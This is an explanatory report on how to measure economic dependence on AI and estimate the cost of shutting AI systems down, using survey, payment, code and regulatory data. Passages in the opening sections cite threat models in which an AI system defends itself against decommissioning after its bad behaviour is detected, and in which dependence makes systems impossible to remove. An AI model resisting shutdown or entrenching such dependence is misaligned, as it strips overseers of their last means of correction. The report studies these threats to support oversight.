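# Measuring reliance on AI and estimating the cost of an AI shutdown

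## What an AI shutdown is and what its cost includes

An AI shutdown is the deliberate withdrawal of AI systems from the people and organisations that use them. A government might order one, or a company might withdraw its own product, because a system has proved dangerous or because nobody can rule that out. In an outage, by contrast, the provider is trying to restore service, though users may not be able to tell the two apart for the first few hours.

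No country has ever switched off AI across its whole economy, so no past case shows what society would lose. But economists have worked for decades on similar problems, such as estimating the cost of a blackout, pricing insurance against computer failures, and tracing how flood damage spreads along supply chains. Most of the usable methods come from that work. All of them require a definition of the shutdown and a list of what counts as a loss before they can produce a number.

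### Why AI safety researchers care about the cost

Switching an AI system off is the last resort for keeping it under control, but that option is of little use if it costs too much to carry out. Let C be the cost of a shutdown, H the harm it would prevent if the system is dangerous, and p the probability that it is. Leaving everything else aside, a shutdown is justified when p × H exceeds C, which means p must exceed C/H. If H is $10 trillion and C is $100 billion, the threshold is a 1% probability of danger. If C grows to $2 trillion, the threshold rises to 20%, and evidence that strong may come late. These figures are invented and real officials do not reason this cleanly, but justifying a shutdown still takes more evidence as an economy becomes more dependent on AI.

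*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that an economy could drift into that position without any AI system seizing power. In the paper's account, markets, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour to run. Workers still receive about 60% of US GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces in a year), a share that has barely moved in over a century. If AI takes over the work, people lose some of their influence over these systems, and firms that keep people closely in charge lose business to firms that do not. This matters for shutdowns because a society that switched AI off would fall back on the people who could still do the work.

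The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a related danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his story, AI systems gain influence by being useful, until the economy could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Reducing the dependence before then "might itself be very expensive". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes small disruptions wearing down the resilience of a society with deeply integrated AI, until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Christiano also writes that some systems might stay because they would be so sophisticated that people probably could not get rid of them. An estimate of shutdown cost does not cover this separate problem, because it assumes that the shutdown would work.

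Dependence alone is not a loss of control. Modern societies could not switch off electricity either, but nobody describes the grid as out of control, and few people doubt what it will do next. Doubt about what AI systems will do is the main reason for wanting an off switch, and people come to depend most on the systems that perform best, whether or not the good behaviour is genuine. A sceptic can also question the trend. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, finds that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress in AI. That assumption is needed to project future dependence but not to measure today's.

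Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted twelve loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, and used economic impact as a proxy. Their middle category, "bounded" loss of control, covers events that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A shutdown is one way to contain such an event, so its cost is part of the cost of containment. However, the economic impact on their chart represents the damage from the event, and an official would also need an estimate of the damage from turning the AI off. The chart also omits the slow build-up of dependence on AI, because they leave human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain.

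### Use and dependence

Two firms can use AI equally but depend on it to different degrees. Suppose two imaginary insurers, Harbour and Kestrel, each settle 1,000 claims a day, with AI handling 800 and staff handling 200. A survey of AI use would give them the same score. Harbour has kept its experienced claims handlers and old software, and it rotates people through manual work to keep them in practice. Kestrel has let its experienced handlers go. If the AI is shut down, Harbour's staff can take on 500 of the 800 claims, so its output falls by 300 claims a day, while Kestrel's falls by 800.

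Use is the amount of work in which AI takes part, whether or not people could do the work without it. Dependence is the output that would still be lost in a shutdown after everyone had switched to their fallbacks. A fallback is anything that takes over the work, such as another model, older software, or people. The two insurers, Harbour and Kestrel, both use AI in 80% of their work, but Harbour's dependence is 30% and Kestrel's is 80%.

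Dependence on AI can also be greater than measured use. Suppose AI did only the first step of each of 1,000 claims, sorting documents for ten minutes of a three-hour job. A measure based on working time would put use at about 6%. But if AI were shut down and nobody else could sort the documents, all 1,000 claims would stop.

Harbour's arrangement costs money every month and has no visible benefit until the AI is shut down. Such arrangements may become rarer because of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Once AI looks likely to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the human skill, even before the automation is ready. Kulveit and colleagues argue this from incentives and give no measurements. If they are right, dependence on AI can rise while use stays flat, and adoption figures will not show the increase.

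### Five choices that define a shutdown

"Switching off AI" is too vague to price. An estimate needs a scope, a duration, a notice period, a list of exemptions and a baseline, and each can change the result a great deal.

An AI shutdown can cover one model, one provider, or all generative AI, the systems that write text and code or make images on request. At its widest it covers all machine learning, including software that has learned from data to spot card fraud or recommend products. The cost tends to rise faster than the number of systems withdrawn, because a wider shutdown also removes the fallbacks. A customer who loses one model can use its predecessor, and one who loses a provider can switch to a rival if the rival has enough computing capacity for new customers. Without generative AI, people would have to rely on older software and each other, and a ban on machine learning would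 remove much of the older software too. Kulveit and colleagues count product recommendation, trading and logistics among the decisions that people have already handed to algorithms. A bank without fraud detection would have to block many honest payments or pay for many fraudulent ones. An estimate that implicitly includes such systems measures something quite different from the loss of chatbots and coding agents.

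The daily loss also changes over the course of a shutdown. Most office work can wait a few hours, but losses grow after some days as deadlines pass and stocks of finished work run out. Later the daily loss shrinks as people hire, retrain and rebuild. Losses also depend on how long users expect the shutdown to last. A firm will wait for a service it expects back tomorrow, but will start paying for a replacement at once if it expects never to see the service again. An interruption of unknown length can therefore be costlier than an equally long one with an announced end.

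A withdrawal with no end date causes a loss every year. To convert those losses into a single sum, the analyst has to assume a rate a at which the yearly loss shrinks as people adapt, and a rate r at which to discount future losses (count them for less the further off they are). If the loss starts at L a year, the total is L/(r + a). With L at $100 billion and r at 4%, the total is $2.5 trillion if nobody adapts and about $420 billion if the loss shrinks at 20% a year, so the guess about adaptation can easily affect the estimate more than any of the data on use.

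Advance notice of a shutdown lets people finish running jobs, export their data, call back former staff and test the fallback against the AI while it is still available. A few months' warning might make Kestrel more like Harbour. But a shutdown for safety reasons may come without notice. *What failure looks like* describes an automated law enforcement system that tries to defend itself against decommissioning once people detect its bad behaviour, and officials who feared something like that would be unlikely to announce a date. Estimates that assume notice may therefore be too low for the kind of shutdown that safety researchers worry about.

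Exemptions from a shutdown are meant to prevent the worst losses. Leaving AI on in hospitals, power grids and emergency services might avert a large share of the harm while preserving only a small share of use. But Stix and colleagues name critical national infrastructure and the military as examples of high-stakes settings for AI, and they expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in such settings. The exemptions that prevent the most harm are therefore likely to cover the systems that could do the most damage. Exemptions are also expensive to maintain, because the data centres, the engineers and the model all have to stay in service even if only a few hospitals still use AI.

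The cost of a shutdown depends on the baseline, which is the easiest choice to overlook. Suppose a firm made 100 units a day before it adopted AI, makes 120 now, and would make 90 if it lost AI, because the people who knew the old way have left. The firm would lose 30 units a day compared with today's output. A productivity study would put the gain from AI at 20 units, and using that figure as the cost of a shutdown would miss the 10 units lost because those skills are gone. If the baseline is instead the 130 units the firm hopes to make next year, the loss is 40. For a shutdown of a few days, the obvious baseline is output on the same days with AI running. For a long shutdown, every baseline includes a forecast of how useful AI would have become, and there is no neutral way to choose that forecast.

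### What counts as a cost

Lost output is the component economists know best how to measure. It includes direct losses to the firms and people who use AI, and indirect losses to their customers and suppliers. If Kestrel stops paying claims, a garage waiting for the money may put off its own orders.

Consumers also lose benefits, much of which GDP doesn't count. A person who uses a free chatbot but would pay up to $30 a month to keep it loses $30 of benefit for each month it is off, while measured output hardly changes. Economists call this benefit consumer surplus, which is the most a person would pay minus what they actually pay.

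A shutdown also imposes switching and restart costs. Users who move to another model must rewrite instructions, test the results again and retrain staff, and when they move back they must check any work the interruption left unfinished. GDP is a poor measure of these costs because it counts a consultant's fee for emergency help as output, even though the client would have preferred not to need the help. To avoid double counting, an estimate should treat the time staff spend setting up a replacement system instead of settling claims as either lost output or a switching cost, but not both.

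Harm to health and safety includes late diagnoses and security flaws that nobody patches in time. An estimate can use regulators' standard monetary values for preventing a death, but decision-makers would probably learn more from a separate count of deaths and injuries than from a single combined total.

Some apparent losses do not belong in the total. Revenue that moves from one AI company to a rival is a transfer, and falling share prices largely reflect expected losses of output that the total already counts.

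The estimated cost of a shutdown depends on whether it is gross or net. Gross cost is the value of everything AI would have contributed while it was off, assuming nobody reacted. To calculate net cost, one subtracts the value of the work the fallback does, the work people make up later and any resources saved, such as electricity the data centres did not use. One then adds the cost of the fallback, the switching and the catching up.

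The two insurers show how much gross loss and net cost can differ. In a shutdown of three working days, each has a gross loss of 2,400 claims. Harbour's staff settle 1,500 of them by hand and 900 wait, while at Kestrel all 2,400 wait. If each firm can settle 100 extra claims a day once the AI returns, Harbour clears its backlog in 9 working days and Kestrel in 24. Neither firm loses any claims over the quarter, so the net cost is overtime, mistakes made in a hurry, and hardship for the people who waited for their money.

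Only some of the work interrupted by an AI shutdown can be made up later. An insurer can process delayed claims, but a restaurant cannot serve last Tuesday's dinners, and an answer that a surgeon needed during an operation is of no use days later. Longer shutdowns turn more of the delayed output into lost output, since backlogs outgrow spare capacity and customers go elsewhere. Even then, one firm's loss can overstate society's, because a customer who switches to a competitor still gets served. This holds only if the competitor has room for more customers, which is doubtful when both firms have lost their AI at the same time.

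Gross cost is harder to estimate than it may look, because it assumes a society that does not react, which nobody observes. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) met this difficulty in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, a scheme for judging before a shock how well a country would withstand AI-related risks. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow without any meaningful response from society, but rejected this definition because it was hard to apply, though precise. Their final scheme has separate indicators for vulnerability (the background conditions that expose a country to harm), coping capacity (what it can use in the immediate aftermath) and adaptive capacity (what it can change over the medium and long term).

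Their worked examples are cyber attacks and chemical or biological attacks, so the indicators do not apply to a shutdown, but the division between coping and adapting does. Over three days, net cost depends on the spare staff and second suppliers that already exist, while over several years it depends on how fast people can train, hire and rebuild. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the scheme on Australia with public data, their main practical problem was that they had no benchmark for adequate resilience. Measures of AI dependence have the same problem, since nobody has established whether a figure like Harbour's 30% is high or low.

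### Three scenarios and a common yardstick

Different methods give comparable results only if they estimate the cost of the same event. The estimates that follow therefore use three common scenarios, ranging from mild to severe.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One provider's newest models; its older models and all rivals stay | All commercial generative AI | All generative AI |
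| Duration | 19 days | Three working days | Indefinite |
| Notice | None | None | Left open |
| Exemptions | None | None | None |
| Baseline | The same days with the models running | The same days with AI running | The same years with AI still available |

Scenario A follows a real suspension. A US export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to disable its two newest models on 12 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The models returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The 19-day suspension contained 11 US working days because the order came late on a Friday and the period included a federal holiday.

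In scenario B, "commercial" means the services that companies offer to others, so people who run open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on their own machines can keep using them. Scenario C removes those models too, which would be much harder to enforce. Scenario C does not specify a notice period because notice mostly affects the loss in the first months of an indefinite withdrawal. Fraud detection, recommendation and other machine learning that does not generate content keep running in all three scenarios.

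US output per working day is a convenient yardstick. The St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* puts GDP at $30.76 trillion for 2025. Excluding weekends and federal holidays, a year has about 250 working days, so output was about $123 billion a day. By the second quarter of 2026, GDP was running at $32.48 trillion a year. It grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, before adjustment for inflation, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That brings the figure to roughly $132 billion a day, and $130 billion is close enough for estimates this rough. The choice of divisor matters more than the rounding, because dividing the same GDP by all 365 days gives only about $90 billion a day.

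At $130 billion a day, the US produces $390 billion of output over the three days of scenario B, so each 1% lost costs $3.9 billion. Output over the 11 working days of scenario A is about $1.4 trillion, so losing 0.1% would cost $1.4 billion. In scenario C, a 1% loss is about $325 billion a year. These calculations only convert percentages into dollars, and the hard part is finding the right percentage. The full cost can also exceed the lost output, because GDP mostly excludes deaths, injuries and the benefit people get from free services.

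## Counting how much work passes through AI

Estimating that percentage starts with measuring use, because a firm where nobody uses AI loses nothing directly when AI is withdrawn. At the end of 2025, published figures for AI use in the US ranged from 18% to 78%, largely because they were based on different units, such as firms, employees, hours or lines of code. Nobody directly measures how much work involves AI, so an analyst has to estimate it from these figures and know whether each one overstates or understates it.

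### Firms that report using AI

The largest regular count comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm answers once every twelve weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026. The rate has since risen to 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a record of every survey wave by the consultancy Kent Applied.

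These rates count a corner shop and a national bank as one firm each. Weighting the winter figure by employment raises it from 18% to 32%, because big firms use AI more and employ most of the workforce. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56% of employment. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census data by firm size and shows that 40.7% of firms that size used AI by October 2026, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

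Multiplying Willison's rates by Allen's employment shares gives an employment-weighted figure of about 34% for autumn 2026. This is probably too low, because the same calculation with last winter's rates gives at most 27%, when the true figure was 32%. The shortfall is presumably because the very largest firms use AI more than other firms with 250 or more employees. Scaling up in proportion puts the autumn figure near 40%.

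The weighted rate is the better of the two for estimating the cost of a shutdown, but it still doesn't measure the share of work done with AI. If a bank with 10,000 staff uses AI only in its marketing team, the weighted rate counts all 10,000 as employees of a firm that uses AI.

The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* cites a Bureau document reporting that, in follow-up interviews, some people who had answered no turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or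 project management. Joining the old series to the new one would therefore create a false jump in adoption in late 2025.

The new question may still miss a good deal of AI use. The main European survey names eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied this pattern to US data from early 2025 and predicted that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose, twice the share the reworded US question later found. The 34% is a long extrapolation and deserves little weight by itself, but managers plausibly recognise a named tool more readily than a general phrase.

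The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets. The share answering yes hardly moved, from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% of firms did not know whether they used AI, compared with the 10% to 11% that Allen recorded in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. If all the firms that did not know were users, the overall rate would be about 39%.

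Non-response is another source of error. Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of the firms approached during the winter AI supplement replied, though that was still 117,000 businesses. Firms interested in AI might be more willing to answer questions about it, which would make the rate too high, but the survey cannot show whether they are.

The supplement also found that, among firms using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were the least common uses, and 57% of users had AI in three functions or fewer. Two thirds used it only to help with tasks that people still did. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. AI had reduced employment at 2% of firms. For most firms using AI, scenario B, the three-day loss of commercial generative AI, would probably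 do little more than delay some marketing copy. This is an inference from how they use AI, because the Bureau did not ask what would happen if they lost access to it.

Executives report much more AI use than the Census finds. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior managers, firms employing 78% of the workforce used AI in November 2025. Allen attributes most of the gap between the surveys to differences in their samples and in what they count. Firm size seems to explain only a small part of it, since weighting the Census figure by employment raises it from 18% to 32%, closing 14 of the 60 points. The rest probably has more to do with who answers and how they understand the question. Allen notes that Census respondents may think the question refers to substantial use, and that senior managers may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign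 of efficiency.

Measured rates of AI use also depend on how AI is defined. In the same executive survey, only 54% of the workforce was at firms that used large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Census question similarly covers older machine learning, so using the broad rates in scenario B would count software that stays on in that scenario.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. These firms might still miss AI if people have meanwhile forgotten the old way of working. Asking how much a firm relies on AI would come closer to measuring dependence. *Artificial intelligence adoption research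 2026* (UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) covers how important AI tools are to firms, though an important tool can still be easy to replace.

### Firms that pay for AI

Payment records don't depend on people reporting what they use. Ramp (2026), a corporate card and bill payment company, checks more than 85,000 US businesses for payments to AI companies. It found that 55.9% paid for AI in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points in a year, and its latest headline rate is 56.8%. The Census rate at the time was less than half that.

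Ramp attributed the gap to the Census question, which it said was confusing and left out office functions. That was a fair criticism of the old wording, but the gap remained months after the Bureau broadened the question. In March 2026, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compared its own figure of 50.4% with a government figure of 18.9%.

Firm size and industry mix do not explain the gap either. Half of the small businesses in Ramp's data pay for AI, while 40.7% of large firms told the U.S. Census Bureau they use it. The gap also appears within industries. In retail, Ramp finds that 49.9% of firms pay for AI, while the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at about 14% as of May. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, the figures are 79.9% and 39.7%.

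That leaves two main explanations. Businesses that run their spending through Ramp are probably more comfortable with new software than others of the same size in the same industry. Ramp's data also counts a business as an adopter if it makes one payment in a month, even for a single employee who hardly uses the subscription. A manager answering the Census might not know about that subscription or might think it too trivial to mention. Other gaps lower Ramp's figure, because its data misses free tools and staff who use personal accounts for work. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index leaves out AI features built into other software.

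The true share of US firms with some AI use probably lies between the Census and Ramp figures. The exact share matters little for estimating the cost of a shutdown, because a firm with one little-used subscription would lose almost nothing. Some payment measures are even less suited to estimating that cost. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a small business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, so a firm that cancelled years ago still counts. The bank separately tracks firms that currently pay, which are the ones a shutdown would affect.

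Spending per employee is more informative, because it distinguishes firms that use AI a little from firms built around it. Ramp has shifted its attention in this direction, explaining in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that simple adoption was fast approaching 100%. In September 2026 the median firm among those paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, not enough to buy everyone a $20 subscription. The median was $813 among the top 10% and $9,568 among the top 1%, which is about $115,000 a year, as much as a good salary.

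A shutdown would therefore hurt a few firms badly and most firms only slightly, at least at first. Some of the biggest spenders probably sell products built on another company's model, so their bills cover their customers' use as well as their own. Those customers would lose the service too, including some who do not think of themselves as AI users.

Spending figures also have weaknesses. The top 1% is a small group, so late transactions can change its figure considerably. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put it at $7,205 for August, which Ramp later revised to $8,568. Falling prices also hide growth in use. Among businesses that track their AI bills with Ramp's software, spending on tokens (the small chunks of text by which providers meter their models) rose 8.9% in the four weeks to 23 October 2026, while the number of tokens rose 37.1%. Token counts don't measure work either,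 because a coding agent that keeps rereading the same files uses many tokens. Spending can also understate reliance, because an inexpensive model can do a job that a firm cannot do without.

### Workers, tasks and hours

Surveys of workers measure AI use at work more directly. The Real-Time Population Survey is a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) use it in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and report that 45% of workers used generative AI for their job in May 2026. They treat this as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions.

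Many of these workers use it lightly. In November 2025, when the rate was 41%, only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

Bick and colleagues also measured use task by task. They could not ask each person about thousands of possible tasks, so they looked up the ten most important tasks for the respondent's occupation in a US government database and asked which of these the person did and which AI regularly helped with. AI helped 61% of those who read documents to gather technical information, and about as many of those who prepare research reports. Nobody in the sample used it to drive trucks or to collect specimens from patients. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but no task had a usage rate above 70%.

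In most kinds of work, some people use AI for things their colleagues do without it. This is reassuring for a short shutdown, because those colleagues still know how to do the tasks and could show the others. But they may not have time to take on extra work.

Bick and colleagues use the task data to estimate how much AI raises output. They sum w × a × g over all tasks, where w is a task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and g is the productivity gain when they do. A shutdown estimate can start from the same sum. Dropping g leaves w × a, a rough measure of use. Replacing g with a loss rate l, the share of AI-assisted output that would still be missing after people had switched to their fallbacks, gives a measure of dependence.

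For the two imaginary insurers, a is 0.8. Harbour's l is 0.375, because it would lose 300 of the 800 claims that AI handles, and Kestrel's is 1. Multiplying a by l gives a dependence of 30% for Harbour and 80% for Kestrel. Surveys now give reasonable estimates of w and a, but none measures l.

In the survey, a is the share of people who use AI, so someone who uses it for a tenth of their reports counts the same as someone who uses it for all of them. This means w × a overstates how much work passes through AI. The formula also adds up tasks as if they were independent. When one task has to finish before the next can start, as with the insurer whose claims all wait for AI to sort the documents, losing a small task can stop the large ones.

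Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all released classifications of what users do in chats, based on company logs rather than people's memories. Bick and colleagues compared three of these datasets with their survey and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four. The classifiers are usually given the conversation but not the user's job, so a lawyer editing a contract and a scientist editing a paper are both filed under editing written materials. That category contains more than 15% of OpenAI chats, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list it as a task. The logs also contain nothing about people who do not use the product, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of all work that passes through AI.

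Exposure scores are also a poor substitute. They are predictions, based on job descriptions, of which work AI could affect. Bick and colleagues found that the scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical jobs tend to have high scores but relatively low use, possibly because of privacy rules or because the workers have less practice with AI. An estimate based on exposure scores would count work that people still do themselves as lost in a shutdown.

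Hours are the best unit for measuring use, but the published range is wide and old. In late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all US work hours, when 23% of employed people had used it for work in the previous week. The St. Louis Fed, which publishes the series, reports that the share of hours has risen since. It is still much smaller than any adoption rate, as one would expect if most users use AI only occasionally.

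The same survey asks people who used generative AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. From their answers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates that AI saved 2.16% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62% a year earlier. For a 40-hour week, that is about 52 minutes averaged over all workers, or roughly two hours for each person who uses AI.

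Of the regular indicators, this one comes closest to measuring dependence, because the question describes a world without AI. It assumes that the worker could still do the task without AI, which may be wrong for someone who cannot program and has AI write all their code. It also relies on workers' estimates of something they have probably never timed. The indicator could instead overstate the loss if workers spend some of the saved time on a longer lunch, because they could make up part of the loss by giving that time back.

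### Code

AI has spread furthest in programming. Around 80% of US programmers and software developers use generative AI at work, according to Bick and colleagues, who pooled four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026. Estimates of how much code AI writes vary greatly depending on what counts as AI-written.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) gives the most careful independent estimate, that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) submitted by US programmers. The researchers trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions from human ones and ran it on 30 million commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a shared project. The data end in 2024, before agents that write and test whole programs were widely used, so the figure is certainly too low for today. It also covers only public projects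 in one language. The classifier can miss AI code that a person has reworked, and it may do worse on code from models released after it was trained.

To get a current figure, some companies record what their programmers' AI tools produce and how much of it the programmers accept. Others count commits tagged with an AI system as co-author. Some coding agents add this tag automatically. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in February 2026 that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, produced about 4% of public commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That estimate leaves out other tools, private projects and commits from which programmers removed the tag.

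AI developers often cite much higher figures for their own work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in December 2025 that the tool had written every line he had contributed to it in the previous month. Cherny's statement covers only one programmer, who was building the tool himself, so it is weak evidence about other companies.

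An invented example shows how much the count can vary with the definition. Suppose that in one month an AI agent generates 12,000 lines of code for a software team. The programmers throw away 6,000, rewrite parts of 2,000 and keep 4,000 unchanged. They type another 4,000 lines themselves, half of them with automatic suggestions switched on. The team then merges the remaining 10,000 lines into the finished program.

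| Definition of AI's share | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines that AI wrote and nobody changed | 4,000 of 10,000 | 40% |
| Merged lines that AI drafted | 6,000 of 10,000 | 60% |
| All lines produced, including those thrown away | 12,000 of 16,000 | 75% |
| Merged lines written with any help from AI | 8,000 of 10,000 | 80% |

If only half of the AI-drafted lines are in commits with a co-author tag, counting tags would give 30%. All five figures are correct, and a company that wants to look advanced can report the 80%. An analyst who compares one company's "assisted" share with another's "merged" share may find a difference where there is none.

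A shutdown would stop or slow new development and repair, but code that AI has already written would keep running unless the program itself calls an AI model. These figures therefore don't measure how much software would stop working. Three days without new features would have little effect at most companies, though a delay to an urgent security fix could be more serious. In scenario C, where generative AI never comes back, programmers would have to maintain the growing stock of code that no person wrote and perhaps nobody fully understands. Estimating the size of that stock would require knowing AI's share of all code now in use, and the usual figures cover only new code.

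### Decisions and services

If AI were shut down, a firm that uses it to draft letters could go back to drafting them by hand. Where AI approves loans or answers customers on its own, the work might stop. It would therefore be very useful to know what share of decisions AI makes without a person, but there are hardly any data on this outside a few regulated areas.

Content moderation has unusually detailed records. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain each decision to remove or restrict content, and most of these explanations go into a public Transparency Database. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or made by a person, so researchers can calculate the share of each platform's restrictions that were automated. But the database omits posts that were scanned automatically and left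 up, and platforms classify their own decisions. Combined figures also mostly reflect whichever platform files the most entries, so a shopping site that deletes millions of faulty listings can outweigh a social network.

The UK's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The regulators counted uses rather than decisions, so a fraud filter that screens every card payment counts the same as an experiment in the legal department. The fully autonomous 2% could therefore account for a large majority of decisions or very few.

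Government inventories have the same limitation. US federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses, and the 2024 list had more than 1,700 entries. The number of entries does not show what share of government work involves AI, because a tool for summarising meetings and a system that helps decide benefit claims each count as one entry, and there is no total of government decisions to compare them with.

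Customer service figures come mostly from companies with a reason to advertise them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. The assistant may not have solved the customer's problem in all of those chats, and the figure leaves out telephone calls. Klarna's decision in 2025 to start recruiting people again, so that customers could always reach a person, is more relevant to a shutdown because the company was in effect rebuilding a fallback. Its share of automated chats would not have shown whether that fallback existed.

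Much of the automation in moderation and banking is also older machine learning, which would keep running in all three scenarios. For generative AI, indirect evidence suggests that full automation is still uncommon. Two thirds of the firms using AI in the Census supplement used it only to assist people, and Ramp concluded in November 2026 that people still direct and supervise most of what businesses spend on AI, but neither source counts decisions. For hiring, medical diagnosis, legal work and most public services, no statistical office publishes the share of decisions made by AI, or even the total number of decisions needed to calculate it.

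### The indicators side by side

The table gives the latest figure for each indicator and the evidence it offers on dependence. Figures are for the US unless otherwise noted.

| Source | What the figure counts | Value | Date | Evidence about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | To 1 November 2026 | None |
| Bonney and colleagues | Employment at firms that use AI | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | None |
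| Ramp | Ramp customers that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 | None |
| Ramp | Monthly AI spending per employee, among paying firms | $15.70 at the median, $9,568 in the top 1% | September 2026 | Weak: it points to the firms most likely to depend on AI |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | May 2026 | None |
| Bick and colleagues | Work hours that generative AI assists | 1% to 5% | Late 2024 | Weak: it measures the amount of use but not the fallback |
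| Bick and colleagues | Work hours that generative AI saves | 2.16% | First quarter of 2026 | Some: it assumes people could still do the work by hand |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions that AI wrote, in public projects | 29% | End of 2024 | None |
| SemiAnalysis | Public GitHub commits by Claude Code, worldwide | About 4% | February 2026 | None |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | AI uses in UK finance that are fully autonomous | 2% | 2024 | Weak: no person is doing the work, but the number of decisions is unknown |
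| Klarna | The company's customer service chats that AI handled | Two thirds | February 2024 | None without the number of staff who could take over |

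## Testing whether the work could be done without AI

To turn these figures into an estimate of dependence, an analyst still needs the loss rate l, the share of AI's work that no fallback would replace. A firm can estimate l for its own work, and financial firms in the UK already follow a procedure that includes most of the steps required.

### Listing services and their fallbacks

The procedure comes from operational resilience, a field of financial regulation based on the assumption that systems will fail. Its aim is to keep services going when they do. *Building operational resilience*, a 2019 consultation by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set out the steps, which have since become binding rules. A firm lists the services whose disruption could harm customers or markets, then maps the people, technology, premises and information behind each one. It sets an impact tolerance for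 each service, meaning the most disruption it could accept, and tests whether it would stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The FCA also tells firms to allow for peak demand and to consider what happens if several services fail together because they share a resource, as they might if they all call the same AI model.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, adapted the procedure to AI. Mapping is hard because AI often comes inside a purchased product, or a team adds it to a workflow without entering it in the firm's register. Shelby then rates each AI component on criticality (how badly its loss would damage an important service) and on substitutability. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if people or simpler software could keep a reduced service within the tolerance, and "irreducible"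 if there is no workable fallback. Together, the two ratings place each component in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Fallback | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Plan for the loss, inform the board and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Another model, people or simpler software | Rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low | None | Check that the component does not spread into critical services |
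| 4 | Low | Another model | Ordinary monitoring |

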